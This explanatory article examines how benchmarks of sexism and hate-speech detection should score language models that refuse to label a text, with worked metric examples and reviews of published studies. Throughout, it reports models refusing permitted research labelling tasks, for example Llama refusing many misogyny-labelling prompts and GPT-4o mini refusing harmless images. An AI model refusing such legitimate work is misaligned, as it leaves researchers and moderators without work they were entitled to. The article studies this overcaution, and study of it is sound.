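# Should a refusal count as a "sexist" label? How to score language models that decline to classify a text

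## What does a sexism test measure, and what counts as a refusal?

Sexism detection is the task of deciding whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, is sexist. Moderators use automatic detectors to find sexist posts at scale, and social scientists use them to study how people write about women online. Older detectors are classifiers, programs trained only for this task, which give every text one of a fixed set of labels. Many researchers now ask a large language model instead, a general-purpose text generator of the kind behind ChatGPT, and take the label from its reply. The model can reply with any text, including a refusal to answer. Researchers must then decide how to record the refusal in their results, and their choice can change which model or prompt scores best.

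Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, used nearly the simplest possible version of the question: "Is this text misogynous? Answer 1 for yes and 0 for no." Suppose the text is a joke about women drivers. One model replies "1", which a script can compare with the correct answer. Another apologises and declines to help, so its reply contains no label. A third replies "1" and adds two sentences on the harm such jokes do. Whether the third reply counts as a clean answer depends on whose definition the researcher adopts. Muti and colleagues also received refusals and scored them two ways, once as "not misogynous" and once as "misogynous".

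### Where the correct answers come from

A test needs texts whose correct labels people have already decided. One widely used English set is EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), which Kirk, Yin and colleagues introduced in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) for a public competition. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) uses it alongside EXIST 2025, a newer set of posts in English and Spanish.

EDOS holds 20,000 posts, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that promotes itself as a haven for free speech, including far-right speech. Abuse may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post, so a random sample would have contained very little sexism. Kirk and colleagues therefore searched for posts using keywords, toxicity scores and a purpose-built classifier, and 24% of the posts in the final dataset are labelled sexist.

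Their definition of sexism covers any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed at women because of their gender, or because of gender combined with another identity such as race or religion. The labels have three levels. The top level, which a yes-or-no request tests, marks a post as sexist or not sexist. The second sorts sexist posts into four categories (threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion), and the third divides those into 11 finer types. Three annotators, from a pool of 19 trained women, labelled each post. They were told to apply the written guidelines rather than their own beliefs, and an expert decided the top-level label when they disagreed on it.

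The Social Bias Inference Corpus has a different design. For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They paid crowdworkers in the United States and Canada to answer whether each post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, whether it was lewd, and whether it targeted a group. If it did, the workers also answered which group it targeted and what it implied about them. Three workers answered for every post.

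Those questions don't cover whether the post is sexist, so anyone who wants a sexism test has to derive one. Muti and colleagues kept the hateful posts whose target was "women" or "feminists" and removed those with explicit slurs, because they wanted misogyny that a reader has to infer. Adding 65 tweets from another collection brought the total to 2,409 English messages, all in the misogynous class.

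The trained annotators of EDOS often disagreed about the label that counts as correct. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) uses their individual votes to count how often the three annotators split. They split on 45.1% of the 1,665 posts in the animosity category, which covers subtle or implicit sexism. For backhanded compliments, such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", the figure was 72.5%, though there are only 91 of these posts. For casual use of gendered slurs, it was 30.5%. All these posts have the final label "sexist", which a model must match to score a point.

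Guo and colleagues studied only the subtler categories, so their figures don't cover open threats or EDOS as a whole. But Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers had similar trouble with the broader question of whether a post was offensive. Pairs of them agreed 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kirk and colleagues also reread 100 test posts that all ten of the best competition systems had got wrong. They concluded that the human label was wrong in 24 cases, and that 9 of those 24 posts could be labelled either way depending on context. Asking for more context is a reasonable reply to such a post, but the test has no category for that reply.

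### Counting right and wrong answers

The test has four boxes. A sexist post that the model labels "sexist" is a true positive (TP), and one that it labels "not sexist" is a false negative (FN). A non-sexist post that the model labels "sexist" is a false positive (FP), and one that it labels "not sexist" is a true negative (TN). All the usual scores are ratios of these counts. The EDOS test set has 970 sexist posts and 3,030 others. The last column of the table gives the scores of an invented model that flags 700 of the sexist posts and 300 of the others as sexist.

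| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the right label | (TP + TN) / all posts | 3,430 / 4,000 = 0.86 |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are sexist | TP / (TP + FP) | 700 / 1,000 = 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of sexist posts that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 700 / 970 = 0.72 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,400 / 1,970 = 0.71 |

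A program that always answers "not sexist" has 76% accuracy on the EDOS test posts but catches no sexism. Kirk and colleagues therefore ranked the competitors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the sexist and "not sexist" classes. This program gets 0.86 on the "not sexist" class and 0 on the sexist class, for a macro-F1 of 0.431. The best entry reached 0.875.

The messages that Muti and colleagues assembled are all misogynous, so the set measures only recall. A model cannot produce a false positive on it, and one that labelled every message misogynous would get perfect recall.

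### Refusals and other replies without a label

A reply without a label fits none of the four boxes. The broadest term for it is "invalid answer", which means any reply that the researcher cannot read as one of the allowed labels. A model's coverage is the share of texts for which it gives a usable label. Refusals, in which the model declines to give the label, are only one source of invalid answers, and counting them together with the rest hides why the label is missing.

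Some invalid answers are formatting mistakes. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a test of sexism detection in social media videos, required replies in JSON, a rigid data format, and reported how often each model broke the format. The rate was 0.07 or lower for nearly all of them. A missing bracket is not a sign of reluctance, but a refusal in ordinary sentences also breaks the format, so the error rate cannot show how many refusals it includes. Other invalid answers come from indecision. In tests by Muti and colleagues, Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, tended to refuse, while Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, tended to reply that it needed more context. The researchers gave both kinds of reply the same score.

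Many providers run a separate safety filter alongside the model, and when the filter stops a request, the researcher receives an error message instead of an answer from the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and filters blocked 2% of the 3,200 requests. They excluded these blocks from their analysis of refusals because the blocks did not come from the model. A sexism test has good reason to exclude them too, since a block results from the provider's service, and the same model on another host might have answered.

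Partial refusals are harder to classify. In the broad sense, a partial refusal is a reply that gives a label but adds an objection, a disclaimer or an ethical warning. Published definitions differ. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill time at an airport, and uses "partial refusal" for any mixture of refusing and complying. Li and colleagues judge a reply only by what it delivers, regardless of what the model says it will do. The rubric in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly states unwillingness or inability; sarcasm, mockery or criticism of the question is not enough.

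The reply "I can't judge content like this, but I would say 1" is a partial refusal under the XSTest definition, full compliance by the standard of Li and colleagues, because it contains the digit, and a refusal under the rubric of *Persistent Personas?*, because it contains "I can't." A published refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. Such mixed replies can be common, or at least they were in 2023, when Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, running with its original built-in instructions, fully refused 38% of their safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

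### The grounds that models give

Refusals also differ in the reasons they state. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied labelling tasks in which the prompt often told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, and they named five grounds for refusal:

- Inability to do the task: "it's impossible to definitively say whether this text is offensive without more context".
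- Inability to adopt the persona: "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions or beliefs".
- A general refusal, with no reason attached: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with this request".
- Inappropriate content, where the example calls it "not appropriate to make subjective judgments about content".
- Lack of context, where the model declines to classify the text without further information.

These categories overlap. The examples for inability and lack of context both mention missing context. The wording under "inappropriate content" is an objection to judging the post rather than to the post itself. For most of these categories, it is hard to infer from the refusal how the model would have labelled the post.

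Li and colleagues also sorted refusals by stated reason, and found that 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Their prompts were requests that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, so the models could object to a harmful act. A request to label a post involves no such act, even when the post is vile.

### Why labelling a slur is not producing one

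Philosophers of language separate the use of a word from its mention. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas"; someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces the discussion back to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine in the 1930s and 1940s and applies the distinction to online abuse. In one of its paired examples, a writer complaining about women in political debate uses the claim that "Feminism is a divisive force in society." The reply mentions the claim in order to oppose it, repeating nearly the same words to describe what a person comes to believe from reading only feminism's detractors.

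In a sexism test, this distinction applies to the post itself, because a post that quotes sexism to argue against it belongs in the "not sexist" class. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and classed 8.9% of such replies as hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation together, Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had failed to recognise mention, compared with 4.5% of those in which it had recognised it. The best systems in the EDOS competition also wrongly flagged posts that criticised the treatment of women.

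The distinction also applies to the request itself. When a researcher pastes in a post full of slurs and asks whether it is sexist, the whole post is a quotation, and the researcher wants a reply of 1 or 0, with no slur in it. A request to write a sexist joke is different, since compliance would create a new sexist joke. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues use the term false refusal for the refusal of a safe request, often one that merely resembles an unsafe request or touches a sensitive topic. A refusal to label an offensive post for research fits that description. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals in their 2023 tests to oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 40% of their questions about what a word means, a set that included "What is LSD?"

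Some labelling prompts ask for more than a digit. In other runs, Muti and colleagues had the models first spell out the assumption behind a post, for instance that women are less qualified than men, and only then give the label. To comply, a model has to write out a sexist claim, though without asserting it. A model that refuses this prompt may be refusing to write the explanation rather than to give the label.

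### Five ways to record a refusal

Researchers have not settled on one treatment. *Beyond Binary Classification* counts every invalid or missing output as incorrect in its main accuracy figure, and gives accuracy on the valid answers as a separate number. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit texts written by people, some of them hateful, removed all refusals before the analysis to avoid biasing the results. For a test with the labels "sexist" and "not sexist", the options are these:

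- Refusal-as-sexist rule: record every refusal as the label "sexist".
- Refusal-as-not-sexist rule: record every refusal as the label "not sexist".
- Refusal-as-error rule: record every refusal as a wrong answer, whatever the true label.
- Drop rule: remove the refused texts before computing any score.
- Separate reporting: count refusals as an outcome of their own, beside the scores.

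## How much does the rule for refusals change the score?

In an invented test of 1,000 posts, 250 are sexist. The model refuses to label 140 posts, 80 of them sexist and 60 not, and labels the other 860. Of the 170 sexist posts it labels, it gets 136 right and misses 34. Of the 690 non-sexist posts it labels, it wrongly flags 69 and correctly clears 621. These replies stay the same throughout, and the researcher only has to decide how to count the 140 refusals.

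Apart from separate reporting, each rule gives a different set of scores:

| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-as-sexist | 216 | 129 | 34 | 621 | 0.626 | 0.864 | 0.726 | 0.837 |
| Refusal-as-not-sexist | 136 | 69 | 114 | 681 | 0.663 | 0.544 | 0.598 | 0.817 |
| Drop | 136 | 69 | 34 | 621 | 0.663 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.880 |
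| Refusal-as-error | 136 | 129 | 114 | 621 | 0.513 | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.757 |

If refusals count as "sexist" labels, the 80 refused sexist posts become true positives and the 60 refused non-sexist posts become false positives. If refusals count as "not sexist", the 80 become false negatives and the 60 become true negatives. If refusals count as errors, the 80 become false negatives and the 60 become false positives.

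The same replies can therefore have an F1 of 0.528 or 0.726, depending on the rule. Which rule gives the highest score also depends on the measure. The drop rule gives the best accuracy by more than four points, but on F1 it practically ties with refusal-as-sexist. On macro-F1, the measure used to rank the EDOS competitors, the drop rule again scores highest (0.824), followed by refusal-as-sexist (0.805), refusal-as-not-sexist (0.740) and refusal-as-error (0.682).

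The two rules tie on F1 but would give a moderator different results. A moderator who treats refusals as "sexist" gets 345 flagged posts, 129 of them harmless. The drop rule scores a system that flags 205 posts, 69 of them harmless, and leaves 140 for someone else to judge. Models that answer everything can also get similar scores while making different errors. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested sexism detection on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and smaller classifiers trained for the task had fairly close macro-F1 scores. But Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while the classifiers missed implicit sexism. Recording refusals as "sexist" also shifts a model's errors towards over-flagging, and F1 alone may not show it.

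### Two complications with dropping and with errors

The drop rule also changes the mix of posts being scored. Sexist posts make up 25% of the original 1,000 but only 19.8% of the 860 that remain, because the model refused them more often. If it had classified the refused posts as well as the rest, catching 80% of the sexist ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the others, its F1 on all 1,000 posts would be 0.762, higher than under any of the four rules. The drop rule gives 0.725 because precision falls when sexist posts are rarer, even if the model is just as good at recognising them. However, the model might have done much worse on the posts it refused.

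Dropping refusals also makes models harder to compare, since two models that refuse different posts are scored on different posts. One check in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) keeps all 1,273 questions and scores every failed first attempt as wrong. Another scores both systems in a comparison on the same questions by keeping only those for which both gave a valid answer, but it still drops any question that either system failed to answer.

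Under the refusal-as-error rule, accuracy equals accuracy on the answered posts multiplied by coverage (0.880 × 0.86 = 0.757). The rule is less clear for F1, which treats false positives and false negatives differently. The table counts each refused non-sexist post as a false positive, which gives an F1 of 0.528 for the sexist class. If a script instead stores "refused" as a third label, these posts still lower accuracy but are not false positives, and the F1 is 0.598, the same as under refusal-as-not-sexist. If the script also averages F1 over every label it finds, "refused" becomes a third class with an F1 of 0, and macro-F1 drops from 0.741 to 0.494. When researchers write only that they counted refusals as incorrect, readers can't tell which of these methods they used.

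### When does counting refusals as sexist raise the score?

The change measured here is from counting refusals as "sexist" instead of "not sexist". N is the number of posts, R is the number of refusals, and p is the share of refused posts that are sexist. In the example, p is 80/140, or 0.571. A researcher can calculate p on a test set with known labels, though it depends partly on how common sexist posts are in that set.

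For accuracy, the switch corrects the label of every refused sexist post and spoils the label of every refused post that is not sexist:

Change in accuracy = (pR − (1 − p)R) / N = (2p − 1)R / N

Accuracy rises only if p is greater than one half. In the example, the researcher gains 80 correct labels and loses 60, so accuracy rises by 20 in 1,000, from 0.817 to 0.837.

F1 has a different threshold. Let S be the number of sexist posts and K the number that the model flags. Since S = TP + FN and K = TP + FP, the usual formula becomes:

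F1 = 2TP / (S + K)

The switch adds pR true positives and R flagged posts. S stays the same, because it depends only on the human labels. So:

New F1 = (2TP + 2pR) / (S + K + R)

The new F1 is a weighted average of two numbers: the old F1, with weight S + K, and 2p, with weight R. It rises whenever 2p is greater than the old F1, which means:

p > F1 / 2

In the example, the old F1 is 0.598, so the threshold is about 0.30. Since p is 0.571, well above the threshold, the switch raises F1 to (272 + 160) / (455 + 140) = 0.726.

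F1 cannot exceed 1, so its threshold cannot exceed one half. When p is between half the F1 and one half, the switch raises F1 but lowers accuracy. Suppose the model refuses 60 sexist posts and 80 non-sexist ones, the reverse of the original mix, and performs as well as before on the posts it answers. Recording the refusals as "sexist" lowers accuracy from 0.835 to 0.815 but raises F1 from 0.648 to 0.696. A researcher who looks only at F1 would conclude that the rule improved the measurement, although it mislabeled 80 posts while correcting 60.

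The difference arises because the F1 formula omits true negatives. Wrongly flagging a harmless post lowers accuracy as much as catching a sexist one raises it. In F1, the wrong flag adds only one to the denominator, while each sexist post caught adds two to the numerator.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a more general result for classifiers that give each text a probability. If the probabilities are accurate, a classifier maximises F1 by labelling a text positive whenever its probability is at least half the classifier's best possible F1. A batch of refusals behaves like texts that all have probability p. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold and compares F1 with another measure, half the product of precision and recall. At the maximum of that measure, the cut-off is half the precision.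 This also can't exceed one half, so switching to that measure would not remove the problem.

Macro-F1 reduces the problem but does not remove it either. The switch raises the F1 of the "not sexist" class only if p exceeds 1 minus half of that class's F1. In the original example this threshold is 0.559, and p is just above it. With the mix reversed, p is 0.429 and the F1 of the "not sexist" class falls from 0.892 to 0.867. But the F1 of the "sexist" class rises by more than that, so macro-F1 still rises, from 0.770 to 0.782.

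Refusal-as-sexist and the drop rule nearly tie for a similar reason. If a researcher labels all the refused posts "sexist" and scores them separately, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Refusal-as-sexist gives a higher overall F1 than dropping only if this F1 is higher than the F1 on the answered posts. With the numbers chosen here, the two happen to be almost equal, at 0.727 and 0.725.

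### Weak models gain most easily

Switching refusals from "not sexist" to "sexist" raises a model's F1 if the share of refused posts that are sexist is more than half its original F1. A model with an F1 of 0.40 before the switch therefore gains if more than 20% of the refused posts are sexist. On a test where 25% of posts are sexist, even random refusals would usually meet that condition. For a model with an F1 of 0.80, more than 40% of the refused posts would have to be sexist, so the model would have to refuse sexist posts more often than other posts. Switching the label on the same set of refusals can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

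Lipton and colleagues described the same dependence for single texts. A text with a 10% chance of being positive belongs in the positive class if every other text in the batch has a lower chance. If the batch is large and every other text has a 50% chance, the threshold for the positive class rises to about one third, so the same text belongs in the negative class.

They also proved that a classifier that gives every text the same probability maximises its expected F1 by calling every text positive. A model that refuses all 1,000 posts gives the researcher just as little information. Under refusal-as-sexist, it has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.25, an F1 of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.25. Under refusal-as-not-sexist, its F1 falls to 0 but its accuracy rises to 0.75. Refusal-as-error gives it 0 on both F1 and accuracy, and the drop rule leaves no posts to score.

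### One experiment scored both ways

Muti and colleagues published results for real models under both rules in a paper at the EMNLP conference on language processing in November 2024. They tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on their 2,409 English messages and on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments. An expert who had been a target of misogyny collected the comments by hand from replies to news about women and to posts on pages known to tolerate misogyny. All the messages and comments are misogynous, so the researchers reported only recall.

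The researchers thought Llama might refuse valid requests because Meta had trained it to avoid harmful content. The Mistral version had no moderation mechanism, so they expected it always to give a label.

Each model received three kinds of prompt, each in a zero-shot version (no worked examples) and a few-shot version (several examples), for six prompts in total. With the plain prompt, the model had to give only the label. With the "implied assumption" prompt, it first had to state the assumption behind the post. With the "Toulmin" prompt, named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, it had to identify the post's claim and its warrant, the unstated premise that supports the claim.

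Refusals count as "not misogynous" in the main results and as "misogynous" in an appendix. The table gives recall on the English messages. The "dropped" column, derived from the two published columns, divides the correct labels by the share of texts left after removing the recoded ones.

| Prompt | Llama, refusals "not misogynous" | Llama, refusals "misogynous" | Difference | Llama, refusals dropped | Mistral, both tables |
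|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, zero-shot | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0 | 0.609 | 0.319 |
| Plain, few-shot | 0.719 | 0.827 | 0.108 | 0.806 | 0.416 |
| Assumption, zero-shot | 0.448 | 0.891 | 0.443 | 0.804 | 0.259 |
| Assumption, few-shot | 0.616 | 0.914 | 0.298 | 0.877 | 0.685 |
| Toulmin, zero-shot | 0.452 | 0.643 | 0.191 | 0.559 | 0.374 |
| Toulmin, few-shot | 0.594 | 0.841 | 0.247 | 0.789 | 0.604 |

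Because every text is misogynous, p is always 1 and each recoded refusal becomes a correct answer. The difference between the two Llama columns is therefore the share of texts that the researchers recoded. That share is 44.3% (about 1,070 texts) for the zero-shot assumption prompt and zero for the plain zero-shot prompt. The refusal-as-error rule would give the same results as the main table, since "not misogynous" is always the wrong label here. The two published columns are therefore the worst and best cases for these refusals.

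The recoding changes which prompt ranks best. In the main results, Llama does best with the plain few-shot prompt and worst with the zero-shot assumption prompt. In the appendix, the few-shot assumption prompt comes first, the zero-shot assumption prompt rises from last to second, and the plain few-shot prompt falls to fourth. The plain zero-shot prompt drops from third to last, though it loses no correct answers. Dropping the refusals also puts the few-shot assumption prompt first, but the plain few-shot prompt comes second, with the zero-shot assumption prompt just behind it.

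The rule for refusals affects the answer to the paper's main question, whether a model detects misogyny better after it has spelled out the reasoning behind a post. On the few-shot prompts, asking for the implied assumption lowers Llama's recall by about ten points (from 0.719 to 0.616) when refusals count as "not misogynous", but raises it by almost nine (from 0.827 to 0.914) when they count as "misogynous". Muti and colleagues noted that the choice of rule had affected the English results and that the best prompt would have been different under the other rule.

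Some of their other conclusions depend on the rule. They wrote that Llama consistently did better than Mistral, but in the main results Mistral leads on two English prompts, by 0.685 to 0.616 with the few-shot assumption prompt and by 0.604 to 0.594 with the few-shot Toulmin prompt. Llama leads on every English prompt if its refusals count as correct or are dropped and Mistral's scores stay the same. They also found that the Toulmin prompt beat the assumption prompt in every zero-shot test. For Llama in English, the scores were 0.452 and 0.448, but under the other rule the assumption prompt wins by 0.891 to 0.643.

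Llama always gave an answer on the Italian texts, so its scores there are identical in both tables. The plain few-shot prompt scores highest at 0.738, just ahead of the few-shot Toulmin prompt at 0.725. Asking for the implied assumption in the few-shot prompt brings recall down to 0.480. Asking for the assumption therefore lowered Llama's score even where refusals played no part, but this does not settle the English result, because the language and the texts are different too.

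### Why the higher recall is hard to interpret

If refusals count as "sexist" labels, a model that refused every message would have a recall of 1.0, and neither dataset has any harmless messages on which it could lose points. A recall of 0.914 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good at detecting sexism.

The prompts add another uncertainty. The English plain few-shot prompt has six worked examples, three with the answer "yes" and three with "no". The few-shot assumption and Toulmin prompts have three each, all with the answer "yes". A model that copied the answer in the examples would do very well on these data. The experiment can't show how much this happened, because testing for it would require harmless texts.

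It is also unclear whether Llama was refusing to label the messages or to explain them. Muti and colleagues counted a refusal to write the explanation as a refusal to answer. The three prompts with the largest differences all ask for an explanation, and the plain zero-shot prompt, which asks only for a 1 or a 0, has no difference. This is consistent with Llama being more likely to refuse to write out sexist assumptions than to label the messages. But the plain few-shot prompt also asks only for a label, and the researchers recoded 10.8% of the replies to it. Its six example posts about women, some of them sexist, may have triggered refusals.

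The appendix seems to count Llama's missing labels as correct but not Mistral's. The researchers wrote that they had counted both refusals and requests for more context as "not misogynous" in the main results, and as correct in the appendix. Mistral tended to ask for more context, so its scores should have been higher in the appendix, but they are the same in both tables for all six prompts and both languages. The appendix's description mentions only refusals triggered by safety training, and states that Llama was the only model affected.

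The effect depends on how often Mistral asked for context, which the paper does not report. With the few-shot assumption prompt, about 550 such replies would have brought Mistral level with Llama at 0.914. A researcher could defend treating requests for context differently from refusals on safety grounds, since they may be weaker evidence of misogyny, but the appendix then compares two models under different rules. Muti and colleagues warned that Llama's scores "might not be realistic", because so many English examples had triggered its safeguards.

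### Later tests and smaller refusal rates

In a follow-up, *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) used parts of both datasets. They asked nine models to identify which of 13 patterns, such as mocking or victim blaming, appeared in each post, rather than repeating the yes-or-no test. They again warned that safety training might stop the Llama models from giving a valid answer. Llama 2 had a macro-F1 of 0.00 in both languages, while random guessing would have scored 0.077 in English and 0.072 in Italian. A score below guessing suggests that the model gave few usable answers, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it refused or failed in some other way.

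*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, checks the effect of refusals more systematically. Its main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable replies, and a second analysis replaces each of them with the most common response to the same item. Combined with other choices, such as whether to keep duplicate items, this gives 48 versions of the analysis. A similar check on a sexism test could replace each refusal with the majority label from repeated runs, but there would be no label to insert for a post that the model refuses every time.

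The rule for refusals affects some models' scores more than others'. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling with language models, reports how often replies could not be matched to any allowed label. For implicit hate speech, the rate was 24.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and 18.4% for Llama-3.2-1B, two small models from Meta, but only 0.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These rates include all invalid answers, not only refusals. The rule for missing labels could change the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by up to about 24 percentage points, and that of GPT-4o by up to about 0.1.

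The rate for Llama-3.1-8B is also far below the 44.3% that Muti and colleagues recoded with one of their prompts for Llama3-8B, an earlier model of the same size. The two tests used different texts and instructions, so a low rate in one test does not guarantee a low rate in another.

Even a low refusal rate can matter for F1 when sexist posts are rare. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 posts, 100 are sexist, about the share of abuse that a random sample of social media might contain. When refusals count as "not sexist", a model catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 30 others, for an F1 of 0.70. It refuses 100 posts (1%), of which 20 are sexist. Counting those refusals as "sexist" instead adds 20 true positives and 80 false positives, and F1 falls to 0.60. Accuracy falls only from 0.994 to 0.988, because nearly all the posts are true negatives, which don't count toward F1.

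## Does a refusal show that the model judged the text sexist?

Most of the posts a model refuses could be sexist even if the model classified none of them as sexist. Suppose it refuses every post that contains a particular slur. If most of those posts are sexist, recording the refusals as "sexist" will usually give the right label, even though the model only reacted to a word. Researchers can count how many refused posts are sexist, but it is harder to tell whether the model judged them sexist, because a reply that only apologizes doesn't include a classification.

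### The case for reading a refusal as a label

AI companies train their models to refuse some kinds of content, including hate speech. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes experiments at OpenAI with a simplified policy that sorts users' requests into four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area has finer categories that determine the ideal type of response. One type is the "hard refusal", which briefly apologizes and states that the model cannot comply.

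A model trained this way has to respond differently to hateful and harmless content, so its refusals carry information about the text. On this view, the safeguard is a hate speech detector that outputs a refusal instead of the label 1. Dropping the refused posts, or recording them as "not sexist", discards that information. Muti and colleagues used similar reasoning when they counted Llama's refusals as "misogynous".

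However, such a policy classifies the user's request, and asking a model to label a sexist joke is different from asking it to write one. The OpenAI policy has categories for borderline requests, to reduce unnecessary refusals. A refusal to label a post for research is a false refusal, and the posts that cause it may not be the ones that deserve the label "sexist".

### A test on hateful memes

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) applied the rule to memes. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a public dataset, as "Hateful" or "Not Hateful". Loading problems and unreadable replies eliminated 13 memes. Of the remaining 487, the model labelled 343 and refused to label 144 (30%).

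In an appendix, the researchers explain that they classified all 144 refusals as "hateful", assuming that the safety filters respond to content that breaks the policy against hate speech. They also gave each refusal a confidence of 0.9, because they needed a number to calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the other memes, they used the confidence the model reported.

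The published totals give a rough idea of how many refused memes were hateful. The table of right and wrong answers is headed "excluding refusals", so it should cover only the 343 answered memes. But its 113 true positives, 104 false positives, 12 false negatives and 258 true negatives add up to 487, the full sample. The reported accuracy of 0.7618 is also supposed to be for the 343 answered memes, but it equals 371/487, and no whole number of correct answers out of 343 gives that figure. The most likely explanation is that the table counts refusals as "hateful", as the appendix prescribes.

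If that inference is right, the 217 memes counted as "hateful" consist of 144 refusals and 73 memes that the model itself labelled "hateful". Of the 217, 113 were actually hateful. If the model was right about all 73, then 40 of the refused memes were hateful, and if it was wrong about all 73, then 113 were. So p, the share of refused texts that belong to the class being detected, was between 28% and 78%. Neither extreme is realistic. If 70% of the model's "hateful" labels were right, p was about 43%. Even 78% is below the assigned confidence of 0.9.

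It is therefore unclear whether the rule helped. Compared with recording refusals as "not hateful", it raised accuracy only if more than 72 of the 144 refused memes were hateful. That would mean the model was right about at most 40 of the 73 memes it labelled "hateful" itself. The rule would have raised the F1 score with only 48 hateful memes among the refusals.

Selvanayagam and Kurti also tried to find out what had triggered the refusals. They sent the image from each refused meme back to the model without the caption, with the prompt "Analyze the content of this image." The model refused 72 of the images and described the other 72. They attributed the original refusal to the image if the model refused again, and to the text if it did not.

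This result is weaker evidence about the text than about the images. The researchers changed the prompt as well as removing the caption, and they didn't test the captions alone. Some of the refusals attributed to text may therefore have come from the original request to look for hate, or from the combination of image and text. The 72 repeated refusals are stronger evidence that the model was reacting to the image, because it refused again with the caption gone and without being asked whether the image was hateful. In this dataset the caption often decides the label, because its creators included harmless versions of hateful memes in which they had changed only the image or only the text. A safeguard that reacts to the image alone would refuse both the hateful and the harmless version when only the text differs.

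Some of the inputs that the model refused look harmless. It refused a meme with the caption "indians evolution after 15august1947", which the dataset labels "not hateful", but accepted the image without the caption. It also refused a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, a neutral photo of a Pride parade and a photo of Ethiopian Jews. The researchers list several of these images under "true positives", so the complete memes may have been hateful because of their captions, in which case counting a refusal as "hateful" gives the right label by luck.

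Selvanayagam and Kurti concluded that separate text and image filters had stopped the requests before the model could reason about the whole meme. If so, the replies were closer to filter blocks than to refusals by the model, and the model made no judgement. But the researchers saw only the replies, and a model's own safety training could produce the same pattern.

### What GPT-5 refused

*More Than Sum of Its Parts*, a later study by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reports the refusal counts that the meme study lacks. The researchers tested models on 1,178 social media posts that combine text with an image and cover five kinds of hate, including sexism. Most of the models refused fewer than 1% of the posts, but GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, refused 261, or 22%. The researchers reran requests that failed for technical reasons, such as broken formatting, so these should be actual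 refusals.

Each post has separate labels for whether the text, the image, and the whole post are hateful. The label for the whole post can differ from the other two. For example, a post that pairs a hateful image with a caption condemning it is not hateful, and a harmless photo and a harmless sentence can be insulting together. The table combines the refusal counts with the number of posts of each type. Those totals leave out six posts, so the rates are approximate.

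| Text alone | Image alone | Whole post | Refused | Posts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | 1 | 361 | 0.3% |
| Not hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 18 | 169 | 11% |
| Hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | 46 | 119 | 39% |
| Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 44 | 66 | 67% |
| Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | 34 | 99 | 34% |
| Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 4 | 40 | 10% |
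| Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | 35 | 126 | 28% |
| Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 79 | 192 | 41% |

The first row is good evidence that refusals carry information. GPT-5 refused only one of the 361 posts with nothing hateful in them, so a refusal was a strong sign that something in the post was at least sensitive. Across the whole set, it refused 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the others. Of the 261 refused posts, 152 were hateful (p = 58%), so recording the refusals as "hateful" would have given more correct labels than recording them as "not hateful".

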